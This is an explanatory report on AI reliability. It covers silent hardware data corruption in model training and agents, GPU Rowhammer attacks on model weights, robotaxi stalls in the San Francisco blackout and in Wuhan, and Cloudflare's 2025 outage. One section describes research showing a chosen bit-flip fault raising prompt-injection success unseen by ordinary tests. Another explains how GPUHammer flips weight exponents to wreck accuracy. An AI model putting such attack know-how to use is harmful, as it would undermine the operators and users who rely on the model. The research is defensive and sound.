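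Suppose that one unit in an AI model multiplies 1,000 inputs by 1,000 weights (the numbers that training sets) and adds up the products. If every input is 1 and every weight is 0.5, the sum is 500. Flipping the highest fraction bit of one weight changes the sum to 500.25, a difference of 0.05% that will probably have little effect on later steps. Flipping the lowest fraction bit leaves the sum at 500, because 32-bit numbers around 500 are about 3 × 10^−5 apart and the change is lost in rounding. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the sum to 1.7 × 10^38, and the other 999 inputs no longer affect it.

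The error would have been worse if the input to that weight had been 3. The product would have exceeded the largest number the format can hold, about 3.4 × 10^38, and the computer would have recorded infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives "not a number" (NaN), and any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN.

Most weights in real models are smaller than 2, so their top exponent bit is 0, and flipping that bit to 1 makes the weight enormous. Many models also use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps all eight exponent bits but only seven fraction bits, so the most dangerous bit is one of 16 instead of one of 32.

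In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) deliberately introduced faults while training language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The corruption could behave like harmless numerical noise, but some faults caused NaN (not-a-number) values, sudden jumps in the model's error, or lasting deviations in the parameters. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) used machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests, so the faults were real. Wrong values were generally infrequent, but some were off by large factors.

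A defective arithmetic unit can corrupt several bits at once, and can do so repeatedly for the same kind of input. So a single random bit flip is a better model of memory errors than of faulty multipliers.

### How often it happens

Google and Meta drew wide attention to the problem in 2021. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines at Google. Dixit and colleagues ran a large library of tests on hundreds of thousands of Meta's machines, monitored them for more than 18 months and found hundreds of faulty processors. Both results suggest that roughly one machine in a thousand has a faulty processor, far more than radiation could account for.

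Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most large AI models) and in 2024 published a log covering 54 days of the training. The job stopped 466 times, 419 of them unexpectedly, and hardware caused 78% of the unexpected stops, according to *Addressing Hardware Failures and Silent Data Corruption in the AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Krishnamoorthy and Zorian, 2025). *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that silent corruption in GPUs caused only about 1.4% of the interruptions, or roughly six. But such a log, like a crash monitor, misses silent errors that nobody noticed.

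*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 per million chips in Google's data centres have defects that factory tests missed, against an industry target of 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million can corrupt data silently, with rates ranging from 318 to 1,857 across eleven hardware platforms. Mitra and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds because their tests miss some defective chips. Meta (2025) likewise reports about one silent fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the bit flips that engineers used to worry about.

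These rates are the share of devices affected. The textbook chapter *Robust AI* (MLSysBook) instead says that silent corruption affects one in every 1,000 to 10,000 computations. That can't be right, because a chip that performs trillions of operations a second would then make at least a hundred million errors a second.

Mitra and colleagues also added checks to thousands of training jobs to measure how often defective chips produce wrong outputs. The median defective AI chip produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days. A cluster of 10,000 chips would contain about ten defective ones. If each had the median error rate, the cluster would produce a wrong output every four or five days.

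ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has since reported a frequency similar to Google's, using a different method. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, built a detector into the company's training software and ran it for 35 million GPU-hours. It found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would have about one every eight days. The close agreement with Google is partly luck, because the detector checked only a sample of some operations and the rate fell as engineers removed bad GPUs. Only three of the 18 incidents had caused a visible training failure.

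Researchers disagree about why chips become faulty during use. Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Tests before deployment had caught a quarter of them, but 40% first showed corruption about a year after installation. Zheng's team blames gradual damage from heavy use, and the vendor's analysis points to slowly changing electrical resistance in the circuits. Mitra and colleagues say that Google usually sees such failures too early in a chip's life for ordinary ageing to be the cause. Part of the disagreement may come from late detection, because a GPU found to be corrupting data after a year could have been faulty for months. Under either explanation, an operator cannot rely on a test at delivery to find these faults.

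If a utility runs its forecasts on one server with eight GPUs, there is about a 0.8% chance that at least one of them can silently corrupt data. A cloud company with 100,000 GPUs should expect to have about a hundred such chips, and its customers can't easily tell whether their models are running on one.

### When the model can act

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as changing a server's configuration. Earlier studies usually examined only how hardware faults affected the model's answer. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) traced the effects of faults through whole tasks.

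For each faulty run, the researchers picked one weight at random and flipped two of its bits, because the error-correcting code (ECC) in modern GPUs can repair a single flipped bit. The damaged weight stayed in the model throughout the run, while the tools and the simulated environment worked normally. They tested three openly available models on 218 tasks, including smart-home commands and scenarios that tempt an agent to do something harmful. Of the 6,814 runs, more than 4,300 had a fault.

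An agent that sends a garbled command to a tool can see that nothing happened, or check the tool's instructions, and try again, while a chatbot answering a single question has no such chance to correct a corrupted answer. In the one set of tasks that allowed several turns, the two Qwen models still finished the task in about a quarter of the faulty runs with garbled commands. The third model, Granite, did so in only 3.3%.

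No agent recovered from a "token storm", in which the model repeats one word or word fragment until it reaches its length limit. These storms occurred in 1.3% to 11.3% of faulty runs, depending on the model. With the main model, faults raised the average amount of text per run by 38%. Runs with token storms account for 96% of the extra text, so most of the extra computation came from failures that no agent recovered from, although Rubey and colleagues attribute it to recovery.

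Subtle failures are probably more worrying for an operator than obvious ones. Some agents stayed fluent and issued valid commands with the wrong content, such as a misread number or an unjustified change to a payment. A reader might notice such a mistake in a single answer, but an agent may already have acted on it, and its later steps then build on the result. Asking the same copy of the model to check its work is weak protection, because the check uses the same damaged weight.

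Faults could also affect security. Some tasks contained hostile instructions hidden in text that the agent had to read, an attack known as prompt injection. On average, random faults hardly changed how often these attacks succeeded. Rubey and colleagues then took one fault that had caused an agent to obey such an instruction and reran all the tasks with that fault. The attack success rate rose from 31% to 43%, but the agent did its ordinary work about as well as before, so a test of normal performance would have missed the problem.

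Some of the other numbers need caution. Garbled commands reached 61.4% with one model, which seems too high for random bit flips, since most should have no effect. The model may often garble commands even without faults, but the paper doesn't give a fault-free rate for comparison. The same model completed more tasks with faults (57%) than without them (51%), so differences of a few points may well be due to chance. The experiment also started with a fault in every run, so it measures the effects of faults and not how often they will occur.

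### Flips caused on purpose

Memory cells sit so close together that activity in some can disturb the charge in their neighbours. In an attack called Rowhammer, a hostile program exploits this to flip bits in data it has no permission to change. Researchers had long known of such attacks on the main memory of ordinary computers. *GPUHammer* (2025), from the University of Toronto, demonstrated one on an Nvidia GPU.

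In the team's tests on image-recognition models, a single flipped bit could reduce a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, SecurityWeek reports. Random guessing would do as well, since the models had 1,000 categories to choose from. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers find GPU vulnerability with catastrophic effects* says the damaging flips hit the exponent of a weight. The arithmetic for 0.5 would suggest the same.

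The university considers cloud operators most at risk because several customers may share one GPU. A utility that runs its model on its own machine is less exposed, provided nobody else can run programs there. Nvidia confirmed the findings and pointed customers to system-level ECC, which owners can switch on or off on some GPUs. ECC would repair a single flipped bit, but the limits described earlier still apply to larger errors.

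An attacker can look for the bit flips that do the most harm, whereas cosmic rays and defects cause flips without regard to their effect on the model. Evidence that most random flips are harmless is therefore little reassurance against a deliberate attack. Fleet failure rates can't be used to estimate how likely an attack is, because that depends on who has access to the hardware and what they want.

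### What detection costs

The oldest approach is to test chips periodically with calculations that have known answers. Meta runs one set of tests during maintenance, which covers its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. It also runs much shorter tests alongside normal work. Meta (2022) found that within 15 days, the short tests could detect 70% of the corruption that maintenance tests might take six months to find. Only the maintenance tests could find the remaining 30%, so the company uses both.

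Tests often miss faults that appear only for particular inputs. The median faulty processor in Google's tests gave a wrong output about once in 1,200 hours of testing. At that rate, an hour-long test has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching the fault. A test aimed at the faulty part would be far more likely to catch it, but nobody knows beforehand which part that is. At ByteDance, the GPU vendor's thorough tests took hours and identified only two of eight machines already known to be faulty. Those machines had passed earlier screening, so their faults were unusually hard to detect, but the faulty machines that reach service are of the same kind. One GPU passed every test after a restart and was corrupting data again a month later.

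A more direct check is to do the calculation twice and compare the results. The two runs should use different chips, since a permanent defect in one chip may produce the same wrong answer both times. Adding a third run allows a disagreement to be settled by majority vote. Full duplication roughly doubles the amount of computing, and *Robust AI* puts the energy use of redundant processing at two to three times normal.

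Even healthy chips can produce different results from the same calculation. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and large clusters do not normally keep the order fixed. Zheng and colleagues made every step of ByteDance's training software exactly repeatable, which changed its speed by less than 0.01%. Their diagnostic system could then replay a suspicious step on separate groups of GPUs and check for any difference in the results. It has handled 40 incidents. Comparing results after every small operation added 684% to the running time, while comparing them only where GPUs exchange data added 4.3%.

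Lei and colleagues reduced the cost with arithmetic shortcuts. AI models spend most of their time multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and there is a cheap way to check a product. Suppose a chip multiplies

A = (1 2 / 3 4) by B = (5 6 / 7 8), where the slash separates the rows.

The correct product is (19 22 / 43 50), and its rows add up to 41 and 93. Multiplying A by the row sums of B, 11 and 15, gives the same totals, since 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If the chip returned 23 instead of 22, the first row would add up to 42 instead of 41, and the check would catch the error. For two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns, the multiplication takes about *n*^3 steps but the check only about *n*^2, so the check adds a smaller share of computation as the tables grow. Rounding can still hide small errors, and the method worked at ByteDance only when the sums used 32-bit numbers.

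Training also repeats some calculations, because the software saves memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. Lei and colleagues compare the two versions. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, uses the same repetition as a built-in duplicate. With sampling, Lei and colleagues' complete system slowed production training by 0.86%. It recognised all eight of the known faulty machines, although no single check recognised all of them.

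An operator that only runs a finished model does not get this second calculation automatically. Checking matrix products would still work, and running the whole model twice may be practical if it is small. For example, a utility whose demand forecast takes one minute can easily run it again on another machine. Duplication is harder in a driverless car, which needs both answers within a fraction of a second and has to carry the extra hardware.

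Range checks take even less computation, so they are worth having, but they catch only conspicuous errors. The software rejects any value outside set limits, so a weight of 1.7 × 10^38 would fail, while a change of 6 × 10^−8 would pass harmlessly. Errors between these extremes are harder to catch. One of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied produced errors smaller than 0.001, and the false 32,809 from Meta's core 59 might pass any limit wide enough to allow for a cold winter. Most of the incidents that Lei and colleagues found had also failed to trigger the training software's alarms for infinity and NaN.

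A check is useful only if it triggers a response. Altenbernd and Wiesner found that repeating the latest training step could undo most of the harm from a brief fault. If a chip is permanently defective, the operator also has to move the work to other hardware.

### Whether corruption in a model has caused an outage

None of the Google, Meta and ByteDance studies traces an outage of power, telecoms, transport or payments to corruption inside an AI model. The harm they document is mainly lost data, interrupted or spoiled training runs, and the time engineers spent looking for the cause. Meta's files went missing in ordinary data-processing software, not in an AI model.

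This may be because such outages are very rare. If infrastructure operators ran their models on 1,000 chips, one would be faulty. At Google's median rate, that chip would produce about eight wrong outputs a year, most of them probably harmless.

Such an outage may also go unrecognised. Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to vendors for detailed analysis, and in 36% of those cases the vendor cannot reproduce the problem. Engineers at ByteDance usually suspected the software first and could spend days or weeks on it before considering the hardware. A utility with one bad forecast would have even less reason to suspect a chip, since the weather and the model are more likely causes. To check whether a chip was at fault, the utility would need to have saved the inputs, the exact model version and the machine's identity, so that engineers could repeat the forecast on different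 hardware and compare the results.

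## Power cuts and physical damage: robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

Computers that calculate correctly can still stop delivering a service when the infrastructure around them fails. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic signals. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, stopped in the streets, and a few blocked emergency crews.

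### The fire at Mission Substation

The utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause. Exponent's *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event* (2026) says the outage began at about 1:04 p.m., when an arc flash (a violent electrical discharge through the air) set fire to a cubicle containing a circuit breaker. More than 120,000 customers were without power at the peak. KTVU's *San Francisco power outage* reports that the peak came at around 4 p.m., when PG&E shut off more of the system to protect firefighters. PG&E restored power to about 80% of customers within 13 hours and to the rest over three days.

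Exponent thinks the most likely cause was an insulating board behind the breaker. The breaker's metal arms pass through holes in this board and had probably been touching the edges. Dirt and moisture then helped current creep across the board's surface. The cubicle had a heater to keep it dry, but the heater was set to come on only when both breakers in that cell were open, and one was closed. Warm, rainy weather had just followed almost two weeks of cooler days, which makes condensation likely.

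Photographs from early November show damage to the board, so it was damaged at least six weeks before the blackout. KTVU reports that PG&E inspected the substation on 5 December. Exponent has not yet published its findings on the root cause, which should cover why the damaged board stayed in service.

The fire may not have caused all the traffic signal outages. Some residents lost power earlier that morning, according to KQED, and Waymo detected failed signals from about noon.

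### What a Waymo does at a dark signal

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns. The company described the procedure in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates its passenger service. According to Waymo (2026), it works like this:

1. The car recognises that the signal is not working.
2. If the software is confident that it can cross, the car takes its turn without human help.
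3. If the software is uncertain, the car sends a confirmation request to a remote assistance worker, who checks whether crossing is safe and appropriate.
4. The car waits until somebody answers.

Waymo's cars normally act on their own, but a car that requests confirmation waits for approval before it acts. At a junction, this is tolerable as long as the approval arrives within seconds.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). This shows that the cars could often handle a dark signal, but not how well the software coped by itself, because some crossings may have needed remote help.

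The city's account comes from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the transport agency filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency management departments as well. Together with Waymo's filing, it gives this sequence:

- **2:20 p.m.** Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo blocking traffic. They have to move it to make room for more fire engines.
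- **About 3 p.m.** Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because some of its own facilities have lost power.
- **About 5 p.m.** Confirmation requests rise well above their usual level, and answers slow down.
- **5:14 p.m.** A dispatcher sends out an ambulance, which a disabled Waymo then blocks.
- **About 5:55 p.m.** Waymo suspends its service.
- **6 to 8 p.m.** The city receives more reports of problem vehicles than at any other time that day.

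Suspending the service stopped new trips, but the cars already on the streets still had to reach a depot or a parking place, often through more junctions where the traffic lights were out.

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals during the first hours. One car did block fire engines at 2:20 p.m., though one car is weak evidence about the fleet. The sun set shortly before 5 p.m., and darkness may have made the junctions harder for the software to interpret.

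### How a backlog forms

On an ordinary day, cars need help for unrelated reasons, so their requests are spread out. Suppose 500 cars together send an average of ten requests a minute. If the requests are independent, more than 20 will arrive in only about one minute in 600. A team that can answer 40 a minute would seem to have plenty of spare capacity.

In a blackout, the requests have the same cause. If each of the 500 cars now needs confirmation every five minutes while driving, together they send 100 requests a minute. If staff can answer 40 a minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute.

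It doesn't keep growing at that rate, because a waiting car sends no new requests. With *W* cars waiting, 500 − *W* are still driving, and the backlog changes each minute by

(500 − *W*)/5 − 40

This reaches zero when *W* is 300. The number of waiting cars rises to about 190 after five minutes and about 260 after ten, then levels off at 300. Since staff answer 40 a minute, each car then waits 300/40 = 7.5 minutes for its answer, drives for five minutes and stops again.

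With only 200 cars on the road, there would be almost no queue, because they would send 40 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can handle. The service can therefore appear to work well until demand exceeds that limit, and then deteriorate within minutes. The numbers here are invented, but the pattern fits Waymo's account of a manageable afternoon followed by trouble at about 5 p.m.

The same model allows a comparison of remedies:

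| 500 cars in the blackout area | Requests per minute before a queue forms | Answers per minute | Cars waiting once the queue settles | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each car asks every 5 minutes | 100 | 40 | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| Same, with twice the staff | 100 | 80 | 100 | 1.25 minutes |
| Each car asks every 10 minutes | 50 | 40 | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| Each car asks every 15 minutes | 33 | 40 | Few | Short |

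Extra staff would have to be on call for very rare events. Software that needs less confirmation from staff works for a fleet of any size, provided its confidence is justified.

Waymo told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That is roughly one operator for every 43 vehicles. The ratio doesn't show how many operators were working on the evening of the blackout or how long each answer took, so it can't be used to reconstruct the queue of requests.

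Communications may have been a second bottleneck. In an email quoted by LightSource, a Waymo spokesperson said that the outage's "impact on local connectivity" had also delayed confirmations. Adding operators would not help a car whose request can't reach them. The power cut increased the need for remote help while weakening the link that carried it, an example of the two-way dependence that Pendleton and colleagues describe.

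### Counting the stalls

Waymo reported that its robotaxis made 1,593 stops during the blackout. Only 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so they averaged about two stops each. The most common figure for the incident, more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, is therefore wrong. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, uses that figure, and KQED gives a similar one.

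The CPUC counts any stop of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers, and that nobody can be sure help was needed each time. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Crews had to retrieve the other cars by hand, 62 according to Waymo's spokesperson and at least 63 according to SFCTA.

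The count doesn't show how long the stops lasted beyond the two-minute minimum, so a car that waits three minutes counts the same as one that blocks a street for forty. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to tell supervisors how long its disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January the company had also tried to keep the number of stops confidential, and that its representative told regulators only that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

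City records contain 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA believes many more went unrecorded because staff were busy with the emergency. It also concedes that it can't easily separate the harm done by stalled cars from the effects of the blackout itself. Still, some of the individual cases are well documented:

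- The ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. arrived 40 minutes late. Staff first called Waymo at 5:28 and were still asking for an arrival time for its field team at 5:55.
- A Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire near Grant Avenue. Another crew had already reached the fire within four minutes of the dispatch.
- Stalled Waymos blocked the city's buses and trams in seven incidents, one of which caused a 41-minute delay.

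Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars themselves. The city documented at least four.

Waymo's hotline for emergency services was overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. That day, San Francisco's 911 centre received about 40% more emergency calls than average. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, ended up texting the locations of stalled cars to Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. He sent five messages in three hours. There had been an earlier warning about the hotline in June 2025, when the city needed Lurie's help to get a response from Waymo during an emergency.

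### Why a safe stop becomes dangerous in a fleet

Stopping is a sensible fallback for a car whose software is uncertain. A stationary car is unlikely to run anyone over, other drivers can usually steer around it, and one remote worker or tow truck can deal with it. This reasoning assumes that few other cars stop at the same time.

If an ambulance has to pass through 20 of a city's 2,000 street blocks, one stalled car that closes a block at random has a 1% chance of being in the way. If 60 cars each close a block at random, the chance that at least one is on the route is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. With 300 cars, each making the same cautious choice as the single car, it is 95%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real stalls cluster where the signals are dark.

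Recovery also gets harder. Five crews that need 20 minutes per car would take four hours to remove 60 cars, even if they could drive straight to each one. In practice, stalled cars slow the crews down and block each other. Six Waymos blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven closed a road at Alamo Square, according to a Fast Company investigation summarised in GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*.

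Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have to free particular cars first, and a system that treats every car as independent does little to help them choose which. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they could spend time on a car that is still blocked while the one at the front of the jam waits.

### A different kind of stall in Wuhan

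On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the road in Wuhan. At least 100 were affected, according to a traffic police officer cited by Reuters (2026). Police provisionally blamed a "system failure". EVMagz reported that Apollo Go's customer service had mentioned network abnormalities, but that Baidu had not yet given an official cause.

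None of the reports mentions a power cut or any other emergency in Wuhan. The San Francisco cars could drive but were waiting for permission, and most moved on once they had it. The Wuhan cars seem to have been unable to continue at all. If a shared network or computer system had failed, hiring more people to answer requests would have helped little. Each car would have needed a way to reach the roadside without that system.

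Stopping was also much less safe on Wuhan's ring roads, even for a single car, than at a dark junction where traffic was already slow. *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that some cars stopped in the middle lanes, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out because of the traffic, according to GDN Online. Police said nobody was injured, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes videos of other vehicles hitting stalled cars from behind.

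Both incidents overloaded the operator's phone line, because everyone who needs the operator calls at once when a whole fleet stops. Passengers in Wuhan filmed themselves trying to reach customer service, and one video showed calls going unanswered, according to The Star's *Wuhan police* (2026).

### What Waymo changed and what critics want

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and had found them effective in smaller outages. Its January filing lists two changes already in place:

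- Staff can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.
- An internal alert goes off when requests about failed signals rise suddenly, so that staff can respond sooner.

Waymo later told supervisors that it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, given its hotline staff more training and begun to sort problems by priority. It would not say how many people it had added.

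Telling the cars about a blackout addresses the main cause of the backlog, since their software can then interpret dark signals with more confidence and request fewer checks. But with fewer checks, people also catch fewer of the software's mistakes. Waymo says its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco, but that figure isn't specific to junctions with dark signals. To judge the trade-off, regulators would need to know how often remote workers told a car to stay where it was, and what would have happened if it had gone.

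During a blackout, police officers may also direct traffic by hand, so a robotaxi has to interpret their directions correctly as well as recognise that the traffic signals have no power. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update in November 2026 because of problems with manually controlled intersections and closed freeway lanes.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. That fairly describes the slow response, but the rule that made cars wait was part of the software's design, and because of it a staff shortage led to blocked streets. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman says regulators should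 now demand proof that robotaxi companies can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

San Francisco wants the state to require companies to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow, hold joint exercises with city agencies, and disclose where their vehicles stall and for how long. The emergency management and fire departments also want their "avoid the area" notices to go straight into Waymo's software, but Waymo's representative would not commit to that at the March hearing. From July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, required operators to let emergency crews reach a person by phone within 30 seconds.

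Waymo replied to the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the regulator's current rulemaking. The disagreement is mostly about what the next emergency will look like. If it is another blackout, Waymo's changes target the right problem. But an earthquake could knock out traffic signals, block roads, damage phone networks and force evacuations at the same time, and recognising dark signals better would solve only part of that.

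Later events give the city's argument some support. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* (2026). In November, robotaxis stopped in flooded San Francisco streets. This time Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). A smaller fleet limits how many cars can get stuck, but a single car can still block a junction. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes one standing in a flooded crosswalk while other drivers went around it.

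The number of cars that could stall together has grown since the blackout. Waymo had more than 2,500 vehicles then and now has over 4,000, according to GSMinfo.

### When the damage reaches the computers

Waymo's driving software kept running during the blackout because each car carries its own computer and battery. But a utility that buys its demand forecasts from a cloud service may depend on a single data centre for all of them. Batteries and generators can keep a data centre working through a power cut, but they can't help if a fire or flood destroys the machines, or if the cooling fails in a heatwave and staff have to shut the machines down to protect them.

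Failover means moving the work to another site, which needs current data as well as a copy of the model. The model is easy to copy because it changes only when somebody retrains or adjusts it, but the data it needs, such as the latest meter readings, changes all the time. If the company copies this data once a night and the first site fails at 6 p.m., the second site starts with figures that are most of a day old. The model may still produce a forecast from them, so this could become a silent failure unless the software checks the age of its inputs.

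The second site also needs enough spare capacity to take over the first site's work. If two sites each run at 60% of capacity and one burns down, the other would have to run at 120%. With three equally busy sites, the remaining two would each rise to 90%. In general, *n* equal sites can survive the loss of one only if each normally runs at no more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of its capacity, which is half for two sites and two thirds for three. Idle chips are expensive, which tempts operators to run closer to the limit. Distance also matters, because two sites in the same city can lose power or overheat at the same time.

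An operator without that much spare capacity can still decide beforehand which work to drop. For example, a cloud company could stop training new models and keep the utility's forecasts running. Without such a plan, requests will pile up at the surviving site, much as they did with Waymo's remote staff, and urgent ones will be stuck behind others that could have waited until the next day.

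## A software defect: the Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Spare data centres protect a service against fires, floods and power cuts, but they don't help when every site receives the same bad file. On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, sent its whole network a defective data file for a machine-learning model. About 20% of websites use Cloudflare, according to Privacy Guides' *Cloudflare Explains Plan for Resilience After Multiple Outages* (2025). Many of them showed visitors an error page for about three hours. The outage hit X, Spotify and OpenAI's services, among others, according to International Business Times Australia's *Cloudflare Down* (2026).

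### The bot detector and its feature file

A request to a website that uses Cloudflare first reaches a Cloudflare machine running a proxy, a program that inspects requests and passes on the acceptable ones. One module of the proxy, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to give each request a bot score, which estimates whether a person or a program sent it. Website owners can write rules that use the score, for instance to block probable bots. The AI acts alone, without a person approving individual decisions.

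The model works from individual traits of a request, called features. A feature might be the number of requests from the same address in the past minute. The feature file lists the features the model uses. Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to all its machines, because the people who run bots change their tactics quickly.

### From a permission to a crash

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traced the outage to a change in database permissions. The chain ran as follows:

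1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began changing permissions on the database that supplies the feature file. They wanted each query to run under the account of the user who made it, so that one bad query would do less harm to other users. The change also let accounts see descriptions of some underlying tables that had previously been hidden from them.
2. The program that builds the feature file asked the database for the columns of a table by the table's name, without specifying which database the table was in. The underlying tables had the same name, so the answer now contained duplicates. If it had once been A, B, C, it was now A, B, C, A, B, C.
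3. The feature file grew to about twice its normal size.
4. To save time, the proxy reserves memory for the features in advance, with room for at most 200. The new file had more.
5. The code that loaded the file reported an error. The code that received this report had no instructions for dealing with one, so the program stopped, and visitors got an error page.

The published figures do not fully explain how the file exceeded the limit of 200 features. Prince says that the model was using about 60 features, and doubling that gives only about 120. Either the file must normally have held more than 100 entries, or the query must have returned more than two copies of many features. Prince says that the number of rows "more than" doubled, but not by how much.

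The permission change worked as intended, and the database returned accurate answers. The faults were in an older query, which relied on only one set of tables being visible to each account, and in older code, which relied on the file never being too long. Both had been harmless until that morning. The limit of 200 was not really a fault, since the file it caught was in fact abnormal. The proxy could have rejected the file and kept the previous one.

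### Why service came and went

Cloudflare's network repeatedly recovered and failed again, whereas a bad file usually causes a steady failure. Engineers were updating the database one part at a time, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part, so every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one.

If a share *p* of the database has the update and each query goes to a random part, a run of bad files lasts 5/(1 − *p*) minutes on average, and a run of good files lasts 5/*p* minutes.

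| Share of the database updated | Average spell of failure | Average spell of normal service |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 50% | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 90% | 50 minutes | 6 minutes |

Once the whole database had the update, every file was bad and the failure became continuous. Gradual release normally limits the harm from a change, but here only the database update was gradual, and the database kept working. The file went from the database to every machine at once, so the gradual update mainly made the cause harder to find.

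Staff at first suspected a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers flood a target with traffic. Such attacks can come in waves, and a network of hijacked devices called Aisuru had recently launched several large ones. Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely on other companies' equipment, also went down by coincidence, and some staff took this as a sign that an attacker was targeting both the page and Cloudflare's own systems. João (2026), a former Cloudflare employee, observes in the newsletter *The Internet Brief #2* that most big outages that look like attacks are self-inflicted.

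There was some evidence against an external attack. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors networks, saw sites return server errors from about 11:30, a sign that Cloudflare's servers were reachable but could not process requests.

### Putting back a good file

Prince's timeline shows where the time went:

- **11:28** The first errors reach customers' visitors. (Elsewhere Prince puts the start at 11:20.)
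- **11:31** An automated test detects the problem, and staff begin investigating a minute later. They concentrate on Workers KV, a storage service that is responding badly, and try measures such as limiting accounts.
- **13:05** Staff move Workers KV and Access, a login service for companies' internal applications, to an older version of the proxy. The harm decreases.
- **13:37** Engineers are confident that the feature file is the trigger and work on restoring an earlier version.
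- **14:24** They stop the creation of new files and finish testing an old one.
- **14:30** They have sent the good file to the whole network and forced the proxy to restart. Most traffic flows again.
- **17:06** The last services are back to normal.

Detection took three minutes, diagnosis about two hours and repair a little under an hour. A faster alarm would have helped very little, but a record linking the first bad file to the permission change 23 minutes earlier might have saved much of the diagnosis time. Cloudflare later put the failure at about two hours and ten minutes, which is shorter than the three hours in the timeline, possibly because it leaves out the periods of normal service.

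The failure spread to other Cloudflare services. Turnstile, the company's test for telling people from programs, stopped loading. Customers need it to log in to the dashboard where they change their settings, so most of them could not log in while their websites were down. Security systems also kept Cloudflare's own staff from tools they needed for the repair, according to *Code Orange* (2025), the company's plan for preventing further outages. The debugging software used so much processing power to record the errors that it slowed down other responses. Once the good file was in place, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard for nearly another hour.

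### A crash in one version and wrong scores in another

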